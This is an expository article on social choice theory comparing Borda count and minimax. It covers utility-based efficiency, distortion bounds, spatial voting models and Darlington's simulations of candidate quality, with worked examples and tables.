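Rules that use other kinds of ballot can beat Borda. If voters approve every candidate they value above their average for all the candidates, approval voting has an efficiency of 87.5% with three candidates, slightly higher than Borda's 86.6%. With ten candidates, its efficiency is still about 87%, well below Borda's.

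### Other distributions of utility

Evenly spaced points are best because uniform utilities are evenly spaced on average. Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2011) proved in *On the Justice of Decision Rules* that when all utilities are drawn independently from the same distribution, whatever it is, the best rule gives each place points equal to its expected utility. If high utilities are more common than low ones, the utilities of a voter's top choices tend to be close together, with larger gaps near the bottom, so the best rule is similar to voting against the worst candidate. If low utilities are more common, the best rule is closer to plurality.

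With three candidates, first place can be set to 1 and last place to 0, so only the value of second place matters. That value is 0.5 for uniform utilities and for any other symmetric distribution. It is 0.57 if the density of utilities rises linearly from zero, and 0.43 if the density falls linearly to zero. For an exponential distribution, in which most voters care little and a few care a great deal, it is 0.33. Even with exponential utilities, Borda delivers about 98% of the gain from the best ranking rule in a large three-candidate election.

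Minimax cannot be the best rule for any of these distributions. Boutilier and colleagues proved that if voters' utilities are independent of one another and the model treats all candidates alike, the rule that maximises expected total utility always awards points to candidates by their place in each voter's ranking. Apart from Borda, though, these rules need points chosen to suit the distribution, which the designer of a real election would rarely know.

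### How the yardstick reverses the order

Condorcet efficiency, by contrast, counts only how often a rule elects the Condorcet winner when one exists, so minimax always scores 100%. *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems* (Merrill, 1984) reported both measures, which can rank the same rules in opposite orders. In Merrill's later figures for impartial culture, a hypothetical rule that always elected the candidate with the highest total utility had a lower Condorcet efficiency than Borda or instant runoff.

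The conflict does not require random voters. Suppose 100 voters rate three candidates from 0 to 10:

| Voters | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 49 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Mean rating | 5.1 | 9.49 | 2.45 |
| Borda score | 102 | 149 | 49 |

X beats both Y and Z by 51 votes to 49, so X is the Condorcet winner and minimax elects X. Borda elects Y. By Condorcet efficiency, minimax succeeds in this election and Borda fails. By total utility, Y is far better than X, whose mean rating is below the 5.68 expected from a candidate picked at random.

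Different ratings could have produced the same ballots. If the 51 voters rated Y at 1 instead of 9, and the other 49 rated Y at 10, Z at 9 and X at 8, then X's mean would be 9.02 and Y's 5.41. Minimax would then have chosen correctly on both yardsticks. The example therefore shows that the yardsticks can disagree, but it gives no reason to expect that Borda usually does better on total utility, which depends on how utilities relate to ranks. The example is also not typical of impartial culture, which would practically never produce 100 voters with only two different rankings.

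Nitzan and Nitzan (2024), in *Balancing democracy*, use a different measure, which penalizes each rule when majority rule and Borda order a pair of candidates differently. Borda's penalty is the majority's lead as a share of the majority, and majority rule's penalty is the lead in Borda points as a share of the higher Borda score. In the contest between X and Y, the penalties are 4% for Borda and 32% for majority rule. Yet in their simulations with independent uniform utilities, majority rule had the lower average penalty, and in a similar comparison plurality did better than majority rule. Borda is provably best on total utility for such voters, so the reversal comes entirely from the measure. It is doubtful that a percentage of votes can be compared with a percentage of Borda points.

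### When the Condorcet winner also has the highest total

Supporters of Condorcet-consistent rules can reply that, in large electorates, the Condorcet winner usually has the highest total utility. Pivato (2014) works out when this is true in *Condorcet Meets Bentham*. Each voter has a utility difference between X and Y, which is their utility for X minus their utility for Y. A majority prefers X if the median of these differences is positive, and X has the higher total utility if their mean is positive. If the mean and the median have the same sign for every pair of candidates, a Condorcet winner exists and has the highest total utility. In the 51–49 example, the median difference between X and Y is +1 and the mean is −4.39.

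The median of any set of numbers lies within one standard deviation of the mean, so the condition holds whenever the mean difference between each pair of candidates is larger than the standard deviation of that difference. Smaller mean differences are enough if the distribution is not too lopsided. Pivato proved that if voters' utilities are independent draws from a multivariate normal distribution, and no two candidates have the same expected utility, the probability that the condition holds approaches 1 as the electorate grows. The same is true of any distribution with finite variance in which the mean and median differences have the same sign. He also proved versions of this result for voters who prefer nearby candidates. In an illustration with seven options and 10,000 voters, the condition fails less than 2.5% of the time.

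Impartial culture falls outside the theorem because all its candidates have the same expected utility. Pivato points out that the Condorcet winner may then not have the highest total utility, but in a large electorate it will almost certainly come close. This fits the gap of only 0.0002 between Borda and minimax.

The theorem is a reply to the charge that Condorcet-consistent rules neglect voters' welfare, but it is no reason to prefer them to Borda. In *Statistical utilitarianism*, Pivato (2013) found that Borda and approval voting can also come close to the highest total in large electorates, under suitable assumptions about the voters. Where the assumptions for both results hold, Borda and minimax will nearly always elect the same candidate or candidates of almost equal value, so a simulation will show little difference between them. Adding voters does not help if the distribution is lopsided.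 A million voters in the proportions of the 51–49 example would still have a Condorcet winner with a mean rating of 5.1.

### Guarantees for any distribution of utility

Another response to the uniform assumption is to assume as little as possible about utilities and ask how badly a rule can do. The usual measure is distortion, the largest ratio of the best candidate's total utility to the winner's that is consistent with the ballots. Researchers often assume that each voter's utilities add up to 1, so that no voter counts for more than another.

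Plurality beats Borda on this test. Suppose 33 voters rank four candidates a b c d, 33 rank them c b d a, and 34 rank them d b a c. Candidate b is everyone's second choice, has the highest Borda score, and beats each rival by about two to one, so Borda and every Condorcet-consistent rule elect b. But if voters care only about their first choice, b's total utility is zero and the distortion has no upper limit. Plurality elects d, whose total is 34. With n voters and m candidates, a plurality winner always has at least n/m first places, each worth at least 1/m to the voter. Its total is therefore at least n/m², and no candidate's total can exceed n, so the distortion is at most m². *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* notes that no deterministic rule can guarantee a better bound, apart from a constant factor.

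The test judges a rule by the least likely utilities alone. If the utilities in this election were uniform, b's expected total would be 60 and d's 47. The worst case also disappears if voters make small errors, because voters who cared only about their first choice would then order the other three candidates haphazardly, and b would not come second on every ballot. For voters who make such errors, the paper derives an upper limit on the distortion of Borda and of Copeland, a Condorcet-consistent rule, that does not depend on the number of candidates. Plurality's distortion can grow with the number of candidates until it reaches a level set by the voters' accuracy.

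Average results can also be poor if the distribution is extreme enough. Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023), in *Beyond the worst case*, gave each voter a utility of 1 for each candidate with probability 1/(nm) and 0 otherwise. In a typical election, only one or two voters have a nonzero utility for any candidate, and the rankings don't show which voters they are. The best candidate's expected total is at least 0.63, but no rule that uses only rankings can achieve more than 4/m, which is 0.04 with a hundred candidates. Choosing at random achieves 1/m. Asking each voter for their utility for just one candidate is enough to bring the average total within a constant factor of the best.

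Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues, in *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation*, looked for a rule that does reasonably well without knowledge of the utility distribution. With two candidates, majority rule maximises expected total utility whenever the utilities are independent draws from the same distribution. For more candidates, they propose the points that would be ideal if every utility were 0 or 1 with equal probability. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and have a median of v, this rule achieves at least v/2 of the expected total utility of the best ranking rule. The guarantee is only a quarter for uniform utilities, and zero if the median is zero, as in Caragiannis and Fehrs's example. With three candidates, the rule awards 7, 4 and 1 points, which are evenly spaced, so it always elects the Borda winner.

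## Voters who prefer the nearest candidate

If a program draws every utility independently, a voter's opinion of one candidate is unrelated to their opinion of another. In politics the two are usually related, because someone who likes one left-wing candidate will probably like the next. Spatial models reproduce this by treating voters and candidates as points in a space whose axes are political issues, and assuming that voters prefer the nearest candidate. *How Many Freemasons Are There?* (2020) traces the idea to Harold Hotelling's work in economics nearly a century ago. Duncan Black later proved a theorem about majority voting on a single issue, and Anthony Downs published a full spatial model of voting in 1957. Researchers still argue over whether distance is the right measure. In the rival "directional" account, voters favour candidates who are firmly on their side of an issue, even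 if a more moderate candidate is closer to them.

### From positions to a winner

A spatial simulation places voters and candidates at random positions, and each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest. The voting rules use only these rankings, but the simulation evaluates the winners by distance, counting the candidate with the smallest average distance from the voters as the best.

Darlington gives an example with two issues, three voters and three candidates. The numbers in brackets are positions on the two issues.

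| | Voter R (2, 2) | Voter S (3, 6) | Voter T (7, 3) | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 4) | 2.24 | 2.83 | 6.08 | 3.72 |
| B (5, 5) | 4.24 | 2.24 | 2.83 | 3.10 |
| C (6, 1) | 4.12 | 5.83 | 2.24 | 4.06 |

R ranks the candidates A, C, B, while S ranks them B, A, C and T ranks them C, B, A. So B beats A, A beats C and C beats B, each by two votes to one. Each candidate has three Borda points and a worst loss of one vote, so Borda and minimax both end in a three-way tie. B clearly has the lowest mean distance from the voters, but the rankings do not record distance.

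### Why the most central candidate wins every contest

Such cycles cannot happen when there is only one issue. Half the remaining voters are on each side of the median voter, and the candidate the median voter prefers in any two-way contest also gets the votes of everyone on one side. The candidate nearest to the median voter therefore beats every other candidate. This is Black's median voter theorem.

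With two or more issues, a similar result holds if the voters are radially symmetric, meaning that they are distributed symmetrically about a centre along every axis through it. The bell-shaped normal distribution has this property. Darlington uses Charles Plott's 1967 result that, under radial symmetry, any candidate beats any other who is farther from the centre.

To prove this, suppose that A is closer to the centre than B. The voters who prefer A are those on A's side of the line that runs midway between the two candidates, at right angles to the line joining them. The centre is on that side too. By symmetry, a parallel line through the centre has half the voters on each side. A wins the half on the side away from B, plus everyone in the strip between the two parallel lines, which makes a majority.

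If voters are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 on each issue, the size of the majority is easy to calculate. Let a and b be the distances of A and B from the centre, and g the gap between the two candidates. Then:

A's share of the vote against B = Φ((b² − a²) / 2g),

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations above its mean. If A is 0.3 from the centre and B is 0.5 from it in the opposite direction, the gap is 0.8 and A gets 54% of the vote. If both are on the same side, the gap is only 0.2 and A gets 66%. A is more central by the same amount in both cases, so the margin of victory depends on where the candidates stand relative to each other as well as on how central each of them is.

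In a very large electorate of this kind, the most central candidate is the Condorcet winner and also has the smallest mean distance from the voters. Every Condorcet-consistent rule, including minimax, elects that candidate.

A small electorate is a random sample, and a sample is never perfectly symmetric. The resulting sampling error shrinks as the electorate grows. When A's expected share is 54%, B has about a 21% chance of winning among 100 voters, but only about a 0.6% chance among 1,000. Darlington's *Why Condorcet Consistency is Essential* (2017) studied such contests on a single issue, with candidate A at the centre, B between 0.1 and 0.5 away, and 15, 55 or 95 voters. Majority rule elected A about 56% of the time in the hardest of these settings and more than 97% of the time in the easiest. It did better in all fifteen settings than electing the candidate with the higher median rating.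 In the easiest setting, majority rule alone was right in 1,532 of 10,000 trials, and the median rating alone in 94.

Sampling error can also produce a majority cycle in an electorate that would have none if it were larger. Darlington writes that cycles can arise, too, when voters misjudge where candidates stand or when opinion is distributed asymmetrically. He tested how well ten rules could find the "true" Condorcet winner when one of these three disturbances had hidden it, and minimax did best by a wide margin each time. He assumed that the Condorcet winner is the right answer, so his results give little evidence about which rule elects the candidate closest to the voters.

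Cycles are rare in spatial simulations with many voters. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* generated elections with three candidates and 4,001 voters, on one or two issues, including some with severely divided electorates. More than 99% had a Condorcet winner.

### Why Borda drifts towards the crowd

Borda can fail to elect the most central candidate, however many people vote. Suppose 100 voters are spread evenly along one issue from 0 to 100, and five candidates stand at 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. In a contest between any two candidates, voters to the left of the midpoint between them choose the left-hand one. The table gives each candidate's votes in each contest.

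| Candidate | Against 50 | Against 60 | Against 70 | Against 80 | Against 90 | Borda score | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | – | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 250 | 25 |
| 60 | 45 | – | 65 | 70 | 75 | 255 | 26 |
| 70 | 40 | 35 | – | 75 | 80 | 230 | 29 |
| 80 | 35 | 30 | 25 | – | 85 | 175 | 34 |
| 90 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 | – | 90 | 41 |

The candidate at 50 beats all the others and is closest to the voters on average, but Borda elects the candidate at 60. Head to head, 60 loses to 50 by ten votes. But against each of the three candidates further right, 60 gets five more votes than 50 does, because 60 is closer to the voters in between. Those fifteen extra votes outweigh the ten-vote loss, so 60 finishes five points ahead. If the candidate at 90 withdrew, 50 and 60 would tie with 180 points each. If 80 withdrew as well, 50 would win.

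Adding voters would not correct this systematic error, because it comes from the rule and the positions of the candidates, not from chance. A million voters spread in the same way would give 60 a lead of 50,000 points. Adding four candidates on the other side, at 10, 20, 30 and 40, would balance the field, and the original voters would then elect 50 by 500 points to 485.

In the quality model, contests against third candidates made Borda more accurate because each gave more evidence of how good a candidate was. Here, Borda still counts the extra votes that 60 receives against 70, 80 and 90 as support, although they only reflect which side of the centre those rivals are on.

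In this example, the Borda winner is on average 26 units from the voters, only slightly farther than the best candidate, at 25. A candidate picked at random is on average 31 units away.

### Darlington's trials

How often Borda makes this mistake depends on where the candidates happen to stand, so it takes a simulation to find out. Darlington again placed ten candidates and 100 voters at random on two normally distributed issues, and then repeated the exercise with 1,000 voters. The better of two candidates was the one with the smaller mean distance from the voters. He kept 100,000 trials of each size in which there was a Condorcet winner and none of the rules he was testing produced a tie. The trials therefore compare Borda with all the Condorcet-consistent rules at once. (Elections without a Condorcet winner, which he studied separately, raise different questions.)

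| | 100 voters | 1,000 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in which Borda did not elect the Condorcet winner | 14,722 | 14,455 |
| Condorcet winner was the better candidate | 10,284 (69.9%) | 12,582 (87.0%) |
| Borda winner was the better candidate | 4,438 (30.1%) | 1,873 (13.0%) |

In Darlington's simulations, Borda failed to elect the Condorcet winner about as often with 1,000 voters as with 100. Darlington measured distances from the voters actually drawn, and in a lopsided sample of 100, the candidate who wins every head-to-head contest may not be the closest on average, while the Borda winner sometimes is. Trials in which Borda elected a closer candidate than the Condorcet winner were less than half as common with 1,000 voters, but trials in which it elected a more distant one rose by more than a fifth.

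We would expect this pattern if sampling error shrinks as the electorate grows while Borda's systematic error remains. Two electorate sizes are too few to prove that the trend continues, but Plott's result implies that it does. In an unlimited electorate drawn from this distribution, the Condorcet winner would be the better candidate whenever Borda elected someone else.

The percentages are shares of the disagreements and don't show how much worse the Borda winner was. Borda elected the Condorcet winner in about 85% of all trials. The rules most common in real elections did far worse. With 1,000 voters, instant runoff missed the Condorcet winner in 48,495 trials and plurality in 69,644, and the candidate elected instead was almost always worse. Merrill's 1984 simulations varied the number of issues, the correlations between them and the spread of the candidates. He also concluded that Borda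 performs well in spatial elections, both at electing Condorcet winners and on total utility.

### More issues, and candidates unlike the voters

The formula for A's share of the vote explains how Borda's error depends on the number of issues. If the gap g were the same for every pair of candidates, the more central of any two would also do better against every third candidate, and Borda would always elect the most central one. Borda makes errors because the gaps differ. In the example, it elects 60, which is closer than 50 to the crowd on the right.

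Gaps between candidates vary less, relative to their average size, when there are more issues. For two candidates drawn at random from a normal distribution, the standard deviation of the gap is 76% of its mean with one issue, 52% with two, 36% with four and 23% with ten. Borda's systematic error should therefore be largest with one or two issues and almost disappear with many, provided the issues are independent and matter equally. If one issue dominates, the effect is like having fewer issues.

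A model with two issues may still describe politics fairly well. *Optimal Candidate Positioning in Multi-Issue Elections* (2025) argues that a small number of issues is plausible because voters have limited attention for political questions. It also cites a result by Anna Bogomolnaia and Jean-François Laslier that a spatial model with enough issues can reproduce any set of complete rankings. The claim that voters prefer the nearest candidate therefore limits the possible rankings only when there are few issues.

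Most simulations draw candidates from the same distribution as voters, although real candidates may be more extreme than the public, or more alike. Moving all the candidates twice as close to the centre halves the number that goes into Φ, because b² − a² falls to a quarter of its value and the gap falls to half. Margins shrink by about half while the random variation in a contest stays the same, so it takes four times as many voters to find the most central candidate equally reliably. Accurate Democracy reproduces 1984 figures by John Chamberlin, Jerry Cohen and Clyde Coombs that show a modest effect of this sort. In elections with 21 voters, four candidates and four issues, the Coombs rule elected 96% of Condorcet winners when the candidates were bunched together and 99% when they were widely spread.

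Borda is also sensitive to whether the field is balanced. If most of the candidates come from one side, for example when one party has a crowded field and the other has a single nominee, the five-candidate example becomes the normal case. Drawing voters and candidates from the same symmetric distribution makes the field balanced on average, but seldom in any one election. A larger field tends to be closer to balanced, with a Borda winner nearer the centre.

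### Lopsided electorates and squared distances

Some models measure a voter's dissatisfaction with a candidate by the square of the distance between them instead of the distance itself, so a candidate twice as far away is four times as bad. Squaring keeps the candidates in the same order, so both versions give the same rankings and differ only in how much dissatisfaction they assign to each candidate.

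With squared distance the best candidate is easy to identify:

mean squared distance from the voters = variance of the voters' positions + (candidate's distance from the mean voter)².

With squared distance, the variance of the voters' positions adds the same amount to every candidate's average, so the best candidate is always the one nearest to the mean voter. On a single issue, the median voter decides contests, so the Condorcet winner is also the best candidate when the mean and the median coincide. Pivato finds that the Condorcet winner of a large electorate almost certainly has the highest total utility when positions are normally distributed and utility falls with squared distance, even if the voters are more spread out on some issues than on others. The result extends to plain distance and to other ways of penalising distance if the voters are spread equally in every direction.

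When voters' opinions are skewed, average distance and average squared distance can favor different candidates. Suppose opinion on one issue follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that most voters are near zero and a few are far out. The median is then 0.69, and a candidate there beats one at the mean by 57% to 43%. The median candidate has a lower average distance from voters (0.69 against 0.74) but a higher average squared distance (1.09 against 1.00).

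Borda looks beyond bare majorities, but it does no better here if the candidates are numerous and come from the same lopsided distribution. A candidate's Borda score is then proportional to the chance that a random voter is nearer to them than to a random rival, and this chance is highest for a candidate at about 0.61. The many candidates near zero pull the Borda winner below the median, where the winner is worse on both measures.

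The position of a losing candidate can change whom Borda elects. In an election with 60 voters at −1 and 40 at +1, candidate L stands at −1 and candidate M at 0. L is better on average distance from the voters (0.8 against 1.0, where lower is better), but M is better on average squared distance (1.0 against 1.6). L beats M by 60 votes to 40. If a third candidate stands at +2.5, L is still the Condorcet winner, but Borda elects M by 140 points to 120 because the voters at +1 now rank L last. If the third candidate stands at −2.5 instead, Borda elects L by 160 points to 140. The third candidate cannot win in either case, but its position determines whether Borda makes the better choice on a given measure. Minimax elects L in both cases, which is the better choice on plain distance but the worse one on squared distance.

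If half the voters are at −1 and half at +1, every position from one camp to the other has the same mean distance of 1 from the voters, so a compromise candidate scores no better than the leader of either camp. With squared distance, the compromise scores much better. A finding that some rule does well or badly in polarised electorates may therefore depend more on the choice between plain and squared distance than on the rule.

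### Polarisation, short ballots and survey data

*Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* used plain distance and compared a single-peaked electorate with two-peaked ones, some balanced and some with 60% of voters on one side. It did not test Borda as a voting rule. It simulated 100,000 three-candidate elections of each kind. When everyone ranked all the candidates, instant runoff elected the one with the lowest total utility in 0.19% of one-issue elections with a single peak, 0.69% with two equal peaks and 3.68% with two unequal ones. Electing the Condorcet winner carried a slightly lower risk of this in general, and a considerably lower risk when the voters were highly polarised.

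That advantage depended on complete ballots. When each voter had a 35% chance of naming only a favourite, about the typical rate in American ranked-choice elections, instant runoff elected the worst of the three candidates in 21.2% of elections with two issues and two equal peaks on each, up from 2.7% with complete ballots. Condorcet methods became about as likely as instant runoff to elect the worst candidate. A compromise candidate relies on second-place rankings from voters in both camps, which short ballots leave out.

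*Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with voters placed according to the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans. It adapted a spatial model by Atkinson, Foley and Ganz in which Condorcet methods elect much more moderate candidates than instant runoff does. The difference largely disappeared when voters behaved more realistically, including by casting partial ballots.

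Two other studies based on surveys are more favourable to Condorcet methods. In *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules*, Zhang, Killewald and colleagues (2025) used the American National Election Studies to simulate more than half a million US Senate elections, including scenarios with short ballots, polarisation and party loyalty. They scored eight rules on whether the winners were centrist, representative and preferred by a majority, and on resistance to spoiler candidates. Condorcet methods were far ahead of the others and differed little from each other, while plurality and instant runoff came last on every measure. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods* combined about 4,000 real elections with millions generated from the Cooperative Election Study. Condorcet methods and instant runoff performed best, ahead of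 several versions of Borda.

The studies disagree about instant runoff far more than about Condorcet methods, which are at or near the top in all of them. However, judging methods by centrism and majority support favours a Condorcet winner from the start, and unlike Darlington's trials, none of these results isolates Borda's systematic error. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* warns that the strong performance of Condorcet methods in theoretical models may not carry over to real elections, and expresses the hope that a jurisdiction will adopt one so that researchers can find out.

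## Adding candidate quality to the spatial model: where Borda overtakes minimax

Voters can prefer candidates who share their views and still care whether those candidates are honest or competent. Darlington (2016), in *Minimax is the Best Electoral System After All*, built a voter model that allows for both. Each voter's rating of a candidate is a sum:

rating = closeness on the issues + the candidate's quality + group attitudes + random error.

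Closeness works as in any spatial model. Quality, which Darlington calls excellence, combines traits such as honesty, health, charm and experience, and it raises a candidate's rating by the same amount for every voter. For group attitudes, such as those based on religion or ethnicity, the model uses a table of how members of each group feel about candidates from each group. The error term covers anything specific to one pair of voter and candidate, such as the voter's mistaken belief about the candidate's policies or their being neighbours.

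Darlington left the group term out of all eleven of his simulation studies, and he left quality out of the first ten.

### Study 11

In the first ten studies, minimax did best every time against up to nine other rules, but Borda was not among them. In Study 11, Darlington added the quality term to a spatial model and tested minimax against Borda, Kemeny, plurality, approval voting, instant runoff and Coombs. He chose these six because he thought their inventors had differences in quality in mind. He counted how often each rule elected the best candidate, defined as the one with the highest mean rating before he turned the ratings into rankings.

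Only Borda beat minimax. When Darlington removed the quality term, Borda lost to minimax as well.

Darlington published no figures for this study. He does not give the number of voters, candidates or trials, the weight of quality relative to position, the size of any random errors, or the size of Borda's lead. The result shows that Borda can overtake minimax, but not how easily. Even that result is missing from the abstract, where Darlington writes that minimax "always soundly beat all other tested systems" in eleven studies with six definitions of the best candidate. The six include the definition from Study 11. In the abstract of his later paper, Darlington counts five studies and says minimax won all of them.

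The later paper gives numbers for elections without candidate quality. In the comparison of thirteen rules with ten candidates and 100 voters, minimax came second, behind a rule that elects the candidate with the highest average rating. Borda came seventh, just behind Coombs.

### The same ballots with and without quality

An anonymous referee sent Darlington an example with six candidates, in which 1,001 voters rank them A B C D E F and 1,000 rank them B C D E F A. A beats every rival by one vote, so minimax elects A. Borda elects B by 9,004 points to 5,005. The referee thought B should obviously win.

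Darlington replied that voters could produce much the same pattern if they cared about only one issue. Suppose the centre of opinion is at 5, A stands at 4, and B to F stand between 6.01 and 6.05. A is then the most central candidate, and B's large wins over C, D, E and F only mean that B is slightly closer to the centre than they are. He challenged anyone who still favoured B to show how else such ballots might arise.

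Adding quality to the model can make Borda's choice the right one. Suppose 1,001 voters are at 0 and 1,000 at 10, with A at 4 and all the other candidates at 6. Each voter rates a candidate by quality minus distance, and quality is 1 for B, 0.75 for C, 0.5 for D, 0.25 for E, and zero for F and A. The voters then cast exactly the referee's ballots. A's mean rating is about −5 and B's is about −4, so Borda elects the better candidate. B's wins over C to F now reflect a merit that all the voters recognise, including those who prefer A.

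### Why quality adds up and position cancels out

The previous section's example of 100 voters spread evenly from 0 to 100 shows how quality helps Borda. With nine candidates, at 10, 20 and so on up to 90, minimax and Borda both elect the candidate at 50. Now suppose the candidate at 60 has quality 6 points higher than everyone else. Each row of the table gives the votes that 50 and 60 win in the contest named on the left.

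| Contest | 50, equal quality | 60, equal quality | 50, when 60 is better | 60, when 60 is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against 10 | 70 | 65 | 70 | 68 |
| Against 20 | 65 | 60 | 65 | 63 |
| Against 30 | 60 | 55 | 60 | 58 |
| Against 40 | 55 | 50 | 55 | 53 |
| Against each other | 55 | 45 | 52 | 48 |
| Against 70 | 60 | 65 | 60 | 68 |
| Against 80 | 65 | 70 | 65 | 73 |
| Against 90 | 70 | 75 | 70 | 78 |
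| Borda score | 500 | 485 | 497 | 509 |

Position helps candidate 60 against rivals on its right and hurts it against rivals on its left, so most of the effect cancels out in a balanced field. Its extra quality gives it three more votes in each of its eight contests, and Borda adds up these gains. Candidate 60 is now the better candidate, with a mean rating of −20 against −25 for candidate 50, and Borda elects it. Minimax elects candidate 50, which still beats candidate 60 by 52 votes to 48.

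If the four candidates on the left withdraw, position no longer cancels out. The previous section showed that Borda then wrongly elects 60 even when all the candidates are equally good. Borda elects 50 instead if 50 has a quality lead of more than 2 points. Results against third candidates therefore depend on both quality and who else happens to be standing. The information about quality helps Borda, but the mix of other candidates can make it elect the wrong candidate.

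Borda's success in the balanced field depends on measuring dissatisfaction by plain distance. The next table shows how much extra quality candidate 60 needs to have the highest mean rating, and how much it needs to win under each rule.

| | Plain distance | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 60 has the highest mean rating | 1 | 100 |
| Borda elects 60 | 3.3 | 59 |
| Minimax elects 60 | 10 | 100 |

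With plain distance, both rules switch to the candidate at 60 too late as that candidate's quality rises, and minimax switches much later than Borda. The median voter, at 50, is 10 units closer to the candidate at 50 than to the one at 60, but voters are on average only 1 unit closer. A head-to-head contest follows the median voter, so it exaggerates the advantage of being central. With squared distance, the median voter's difference equals the average difference, so minimax switches at exactly the right point, while Borda switches too early.

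The mismatch shrinks when there are more issues. For candidates near the centre of a symmetric electorate, centrality counts about twice as much in a direct contest as in the mean rating when there are two issues, but only about 11% more when there are ten. Darlington used two issues throughout, and in his later paper he rated candidates by plain distance. If he did the same in Study 11, the mismatch may explain part of Borda's win, but he did not test this.

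### What moves the crossover

Suppose that voters are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 on each issue, that they penalise squared distance, and that each rating contains an independent error with standard deviation σ. Define a candidate's appeal as quality minus the square of the distance from the centre. If g is the gap between A and B, then:

A's share of the vote against B = Φ((A's appeal − B's appeal) / √(4g² + 2σ²)).

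Without quality or error, this reduces to the formula in the previous section. Appeal also determines the mean rating, so in a very large electorate the candidate with the highest mean rating wins every head-to-head contest. Minimax therefore elects that candidate, whatever the weight on quality. Borda can elect a different candidate because the gap g differs from pair to pair.

Larger voter errors favour Borda. They add the same variance, 2σ², to every comparison between two candidates, so it matters less that some pairs are farther apart than others. With five equally good candidates at 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 and a very large electorate, Borda elects the one at 0.3 if voters make no errors. Once σ exceeds about 0.66, it elects the one at 0, who is the correct winner. Errors also make each direct contest less reliable, and Borda reduces their effect by averaging over several contests.

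The size of error needed to favour Borda depends on the field of candidates. With candidates at −0.6, −0.3, 0, 0.3 and 0.6, errors of 1 are enough to make Borda scores slightly more reliable than a direct contest for telling the centre candidate from a neighbour. In the one-sided field, the errors must be about 5, which far outweighs the voters' views on the issue.

Increasing the number of voters generally favours minimax, because sampling error shrinks while Borda's systematic error remains. The exception is when the model combines plain distance with candidate quality, because minimax then has a systematic error too. The nine-candidate example would have the same result with a million voters.

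As quality gains weight relative to position, the elections more closely resemble the pure quality model, in which averaging over rivals gives Borda its advantage. But if quality differences are also large compared with voters' errors in judging them, nearly all voters rank the candidates the same way, and every rule elects the same one. Borda's lead should therefore be largest when quality differences are large enough to matter relative to position but small enough for voters to misjudge.

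| Change | Rule that gains | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Larger errors | Borda | Derived, for squared distance |
| More voters | Minimax | Derived, for squared distance; simulated by Darlington without quality |
| More weight on quality | Borda, until voters nearly all agree | Derived for the extremes; simulated by Darlington at one unreported weight |

These derivations give the direction of each effect, but not the weight at which the two rules are equally good across randomly drawn elections. Finding that weight would take a simulation that varies quality, error and electorate size together.

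### Darlington's reasons for discounting the result

Darlington thought the result had little practical importance. His first reason is that Borda lacks Condorcet consistency, which he considers indispensable. But Study 11 tested how well rules find the candidate with the highest mean rating, so its result bears on whether Condorcet consistency is worth having. In his later paper, Darlington proposes settling conflicts between such criteria by simulating elections and checking which criterion leads to better candidates. By that standard, Study 11 counts against Condorcet consistency whenever candidate quality matters enough.

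Darlington's own reasoning elsewhere also supports Borda. Defending minimax against the charge that losing candidates can affect its choice, he imagines a ten-candidate race in which A beats B by one vote, but B beats the other eight by much wider margins than A does. He doubts that those margins should be ignored, but a Condorcet-consistent rule such as minimax must ignore them if A also beats the other eight.

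He also makes a practical argument for the property. Burlington, Vermont, abandoned instant runoff after the rule eliminated the Condorcet winner in the 2009 mayoral election, and he takes this as a sign that the public cares about Condorcet winners. But this is only one town, and its voters rejected instant runoff, not Borda.

Tideman and Plassmann (2014) provide better support in *Which voting rule is most likely to choose the "best" candidate?* They compared fourteen rules in elections simulated with a spatial model that reproduces the statistical structure of real ones. Black's rule tended to do best, especially with few voters. This favours using Borda only when there is no Condorcet winner, at least in elections that fit their model. But Black's rule would miss the kind of gain Borda makes in the nine-candidate example, because it would elect the Condorcet winner there, as minimax does.

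Darlington's second reason is that Borda is vulnerable to strategic voting. This is a serious objection to using Borda in public elections, but it doesn't affect which rule best identifies the strongest candidate when voters are honest, as they were in all eleven studies.

The third reason is that quality hardly varies among serious candidates. Darlington argues that petitions, endorsements and other hurdles remove unsuitable people long before election day, while leaving policy differences largely intact. But some variation in quality remains after screening. If quality is normally distributed among would-be candidates and only the best 0.1% reach the ballot, its standard deviation on the ballot is still 26% of that in the whole pool. If the best 1% reach the ballot, the figure is 31%.

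Whether the remaining quality differences matter depends on how much voters care about quality relative to the issues. In the nine-candidate example with plain distance, Borda made a better choice than minimax whenever candidate 60's quality lead was between about 12% and 35% of the standard deviation of voters' positions. Screening may also be weak in clubs, committees and competitions. Darlington himself says a pure quality model may suit a nonprofit whose members agree on its goals and are choosing a president.

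Darlington also relies on earlier work by Tideman and Plassmann, who found that a spatial model fitted real elections far better than eleven other models. He says those eleven all had quality and error terms but no positions. Their poor fit shows that quality cannot replace position, but leaves open whether adding quality to a spatial model would improve the fit. In his later paper, he concedes that candidates might well differ in both and that such analyses cannot rule this out.

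### Leaving quality out to produce more paradoxes

Darlington's later paper gives a different reason for omitting quality. Condorcet-consistent rules can disagree only in a Condorcet paradox, and he found in unpublished simulations that differences in quality make paradoxes rarer. The formula above shows why. A paradox occurs only if the sample of voters reverses the majority in at least one contest. If A is at the centre and B is 0.5 away, A wins 60% of the vote when they are equally good and voters make no errors. If A's quality is one point higher, A wins 89%, and a random sample of voters will hardly ever reverse a majority that large.

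The argument for leaving out candidate quality is sound when comparing minimax with Schulze. Even without quality, Darlington needed more than 12 million trials with five candidates and 75 voters to collect 20,000 paradoxes. Adding quality would have made the search longer, and the two rules could still have differed only in paradoxes, although it might have changed which rule did better in them.

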